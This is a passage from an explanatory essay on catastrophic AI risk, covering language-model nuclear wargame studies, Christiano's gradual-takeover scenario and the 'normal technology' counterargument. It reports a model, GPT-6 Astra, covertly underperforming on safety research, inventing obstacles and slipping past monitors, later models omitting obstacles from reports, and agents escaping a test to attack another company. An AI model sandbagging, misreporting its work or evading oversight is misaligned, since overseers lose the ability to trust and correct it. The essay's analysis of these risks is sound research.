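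Petrov's doubt about the five missiles resembles Paul Meehl's example of the professor with a broken leg, in which a person notices something that past data do not cover. A language model might notice it too, but nobody could test its judgment on real cases, because no nuclear attack has ever followed such a warning. Another officer might have decided differently. However, Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported an attack.

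### What survival can prove

The lack of a nuclear war does not show that people handle false alarms reliably. If each alarm had a 50% chance of starting a war, the world would still have a 25% chance of getting through two alarms without one.

If a nuclear war would have killed everyone who might have studied it, any historian would look back on a past without one, however high the risk had been. Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this, but it makes humanity's survival weaker evidence of low risk than an airline's crash-free record, because people would have been left to record a crash.

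Near misses are more informative than survival itself, because historians can examine how many safeguards failed and how many remained each time. The check against other sensors worked quickly in 1979, but more depended on one man's judgment in 1983.

### Language models in simulated crises

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested how language models behave in invented crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, they had eight copies of one model each run a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers told the models that their actions had real consequences and did not mention that the countries were simulated.

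The research team's policy brief, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), reports on a wargame played by five language models. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even when the game began without a conflict. They tended to build up their armies against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive model was the only one that had not been trained on human feedback. All five models are now very old, and the experiment had no human players.

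*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people. In a war game, 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised an American president during a confrontation with China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models played the same game separately. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models were not consistently more aggressive than the experts. They were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon, but the two newer ones were more likely to let an AI weapon pick targets. Describing the simulated advisers as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what the models did. The game offered no nuclear options.

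*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most alarming results. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose from a list of 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Their actions did not have to match their announcements. The simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents.

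At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule escalated its slightly less extreme choices. No model selected any of the eight options for making concessions. A nuclear threat or strike led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a fixed last turn. Without that deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against another model. With the deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its games. A safety test without a deadline would have given a misleading picture of the model.

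The game's rules partly explain the 95%. Whichever side escalated further on a turn gained territory, and territory decided the winner. No player had family in the targeted cities. People playing by the same rules might also have used nuclear weapons often, but Payne did not test any. Comparing these games with the real record since 1945 would be unfair to the models, because real leaders do not win by gaining territory in a game. Payne also warns that the human taboo against nuclear weapons may look stronger than it is, since we can only study crises that ended without their use.

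*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for one-off recommendations instead of having them play to win. Across 76 crisis scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

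A rate of 1.9% is less reassuring over a long crisis. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game that long would be 45%.

The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, all five answers matched only 43% of the time, so a leader who asked once could get advice that the model would not give if asked again. This benchmark has no human comparison either, so none of the three nuclear experiments shows whether models are more dangerous than the leaders they might advise.

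Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model could still influence such a decision by summarising the intelligence or drafting the options, as the software did for the officers who approved the strike on Minab.

### How AI could do more damage than people

A bad policy usually affects only the country that adopts it. When China took grain from its farmers on the basis of false reports, its neighbours did not do the same. But people in many countries use the same few AI models, so a single fault could cause harm in all those countries at once, as with the thousand hospitals that shared one system. The forum post *AI demands unprecedented reliability* gives the example of the Irish potato. Ireland's poor depended on one high-yielding variety, and when blight destroyed it in the 1840s, about a million people died.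 The post argues that useful things are hard to give up once a society relies on them, so AI needs to be more reliable than any earlier technology.

Software can also act so fast that it does great damage before anyone intervenes. The Chinese famine lasted three years, so officials who knew about the deaths had time to stop it. Most of them did nothing, which suggests that extra time helps only if someone is willing and able to act.

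People might also lose the ability to reverse decisions. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described how this could happen gradually in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019). Companies and governments train AI to improve what they can measure, which is not quite what they want. A police force, for example, might get fewer reported crimes instead of fewer crimes. People notice such problems and correct the measurements, but over time AI does more of the reasoning that society relies on, and people understand less of it. Changing course then becomes harder because millions of systems are good at keeping the numbers up, and people lose control without any clear moment when it happens.

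In the second part, training accidentally produces systems that seek influence. Such a system would behave well while it was weak, because good behaviour is the best way to be kept and given more to do. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster puts society under strain. Some systems stop doing what people want, and others that depend on them fail. By then, society relies too heavily on automation to switch everything off.

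Christiano's essay describes a scenario, and the evidence so far supports only its early steps. Doctors may lose skill when they rely on AI, and companies have cut the staff who used to do the work. Each firm has little reason to pay for human backup that mainly protects others. However, Klarna and Commonwealth Bank brought people back when automation fell short.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step of such an argument needs its own evidence. People who hand decisions to AI may keep the right to overrule it and the means to replace it, so handing over decisions is not the same as losing control. Even a huge disaster may not be permanent, because people live in many different places and some could survive and rebuild. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, and most of the countries involved recovered within a generation.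 The paper treats three outcomes as permanent: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and a lasting loss of human influence over the future, which could happen even if everyone was alive and well fed.

### Failures that an error rate does not measure

Testing a sample of decisions works if the system behaves the same way in the test as in use. But Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests and ran the engine cleanly only during them. American regulators said in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. More tests of the same kind would still have produced good results.

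Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that behaved differently during emissions tests. Training could produce similar behaviour in an AI model without anyone intending it. A model that had acquired its own aims might work carefully wherever it expected to be checked, and its measured error rate would then be very low. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

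A model's failures can be concentrated in one sensitive kind of work. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra, then the company's newest model, was doing poor work on safety research. It abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. A project to test whether models sabotage their work was stuck for days, then moved quickly once the researchers switched models.

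OpenAI then gave Astra pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items in the capability version and 10% in the safety version. OpenAI's previous model showed essentially no gap, according to thezvi's commentary *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, which quotes the study at length.

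IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study, gives further results:

| Attempts included | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All | 6 percentage points |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without those where Astra's written reasoning showed a decision to hold back | 4.7 |
| Also without those where it expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

So most of the gap came from attempts in which Astra neither refused nor wrote down any decision to do less. OpenAI's automatic monitors mostly failed to detect the problem.

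OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to hinder safety research as part of a plan. OpenAI's simplest explanation is that Astra was too cautious. Safety researchers often ask a model to do things that look harmful, such as helping another model evade its monitors, and Astra may have been reluctant to help but unwilling to refuse. Telling it to be careful made the gap 50% larger. The gap also grew from almost nothing to six points during training, and one of the automatic graders used in training tended to score quiet underperformance above both open refusal and finished work. OpenAI could not establish whether that grader was the cause.

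Even if the motive was harmless, an average score would have hidden the failure. Suppose safety research makes up 5% of a model's work. If the model's success rate on that research falls from 16% to 10%, its overall rate falls only from 16% to 15.7%. Yet people rely on that research to find out whether models are safe.

Hidden failures remain a problem in newer models. OpenAI says that Astra's successors, released in November, more often left out known obstacles when reporting on their work, as thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The larger successor also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

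### The case that AI is a normal technology

The best-known argument against catastrophic predictions is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades, and they think people can stay in control without drastic measures.

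Their argument depends largely on how slowly organisations adopt AI where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as assessing criminals or detecting child abuse. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Driverless cars took more than twenty years to develop because each improvement had to be safe enough to try on real roads. Regulators also step in after accidents, as they did with trading halts after the flash crash.

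Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would give a dangerous system enough control to cause a catastrophe. They argue that an AI has to prove itself on less important decisions before people let it make important ones, and that a system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail on the less important decisions first.

This argument is convincing for ordinary incompetence, which shows up in minor tasks as well as major ones. It is less convincing for a system that behaves well in order to be given more power, because such a system would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix. Astra's case supports both sides. OpenAI did find the problem, but mainly because a stalled project frustrated its staff, after its monitors had let the problem through.

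Their claim about slow adoption also fits some sectors better than others. It fits aviation and American radiology, where a regulator has to approve the change. But hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis program before anyone had tested it independently, and the American military was using a language model in its targeting system within a few years of the technology appearing. AI companies don't need anyone's permission to use new models in their own research.

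Refusing to use AI would also cause deaths. According to the World Health Organization, road crashes kill about 1.19 million people a year. If driverless cars halved that number, they would save about 30 million lives in 50 years, roughly as many as the Chinese famine killed. Better information might also have prevented some of the disasters in the table. Software can now detect a failed harvest in satellite images even when local officials lie about it, although a government still has to act on what it learns.

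A yearly chance of 1 in 14,000 that AI killed everyone alive would cancel out the lives saved by driving software, even without counting future generations. But a country can have safer roads without accepting that risk. Driving software does not need the ability to break into computer networks or design its own successors, so the benefits of narrow systems are a poor argument for building general ones with fewer precautions.

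### Whether accidents can act as a brake

Accidents have often led to better safeguards. After the false alarm of 1979, the American air defence command built a site for running tests away from the live warning system. The Bhopal leak led the United States to require companies that store dangerous chemicals to tell nearby communities about them.

AI companies have reacted to small failures as well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company suspended internal access to a model in July 2026 after it misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI wrote new tests and added monitoring before letting some staff use the model again. The agents that escaped from an OpenAI test that month also tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites their attack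 on the AI company Hugging Face as one reason for strengthening the company's safeguards. OpenAI also paused parts of its work on its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading AI company publicly slowed a model's development because of its hacking ability.

The delay was short. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that OpenAI released the model on 3 September, while the company was trying to win business customers back from its rival Anthropic. OpenAI's researchers had first noticed the model's poor work on safety research two weeks earlier, and the company published its findings two months after the release.

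A brake of this kind works only if a failure that people can recover from comes first and leads them to fix the cause. Let u be the share of failures that are irreversible, and r the chance that people fix the underlying problem after a recoverable one. If the system otherwise stays in use indefinitely, the chance that an irreversible failure happens before the fix is

u ÷ (u + (1 − u) × r)

| Share of failures that are irreversible | People always fix the cause | 10% chance of a fix each time | 1% chance of a fix each time |
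|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 91% | 99% |

Past cases suggest that people often fail to fix the cause of a problem the first time. The Boeing 737 MAX kept flying after one crash, Waymo's cars went on passing school buses after a software repair, and officials ignored warnings about Robodebt for years. In the summer of 1959, China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policies behind the famine. Mao Zedong dismissed him, and the government kept those policies for more than a year while millions died.

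The share of failures that are irreversible is much harder to estimate, and disagreements about AI risk are largely about this share. For ordinary faults it is probably tiny, since small accidents vastly outnumber large ones. If so, even a slow response might be enough. But a system that concealed its aims would have a reason to avoid small failures, so people would get few or no warnings. There have been plenty of warnings from models so far, which is some evidence that today's systems do not behave that way. It is weaker evidence about future systems, because the record would not include failures that a model successfully hid.

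A clear warning helps only if people can do without the system. Regulators could ground the Boeing 737 MAX because airlines had other aircraft to fly. If hospitals, power companies and armies all depended on a few AI models, switching off a faulty one might itself cause a disaster.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt the wrong rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait for proof. Waiting makes sense when the first accident will be small enough to learn from, but if it might be larger, safeguards have to be in place beforehand. A commenter on *AI demands unprecedented reliability* suggests copying nuclear reactor designers, who assume that every cooling system will eventually fail. Some reactors have a concrete floor shaped to spread out molten fuel without power or an operator. For AI, the commenter proposes keeping a record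 of every large computing centre and a plan for disconnecting each one.
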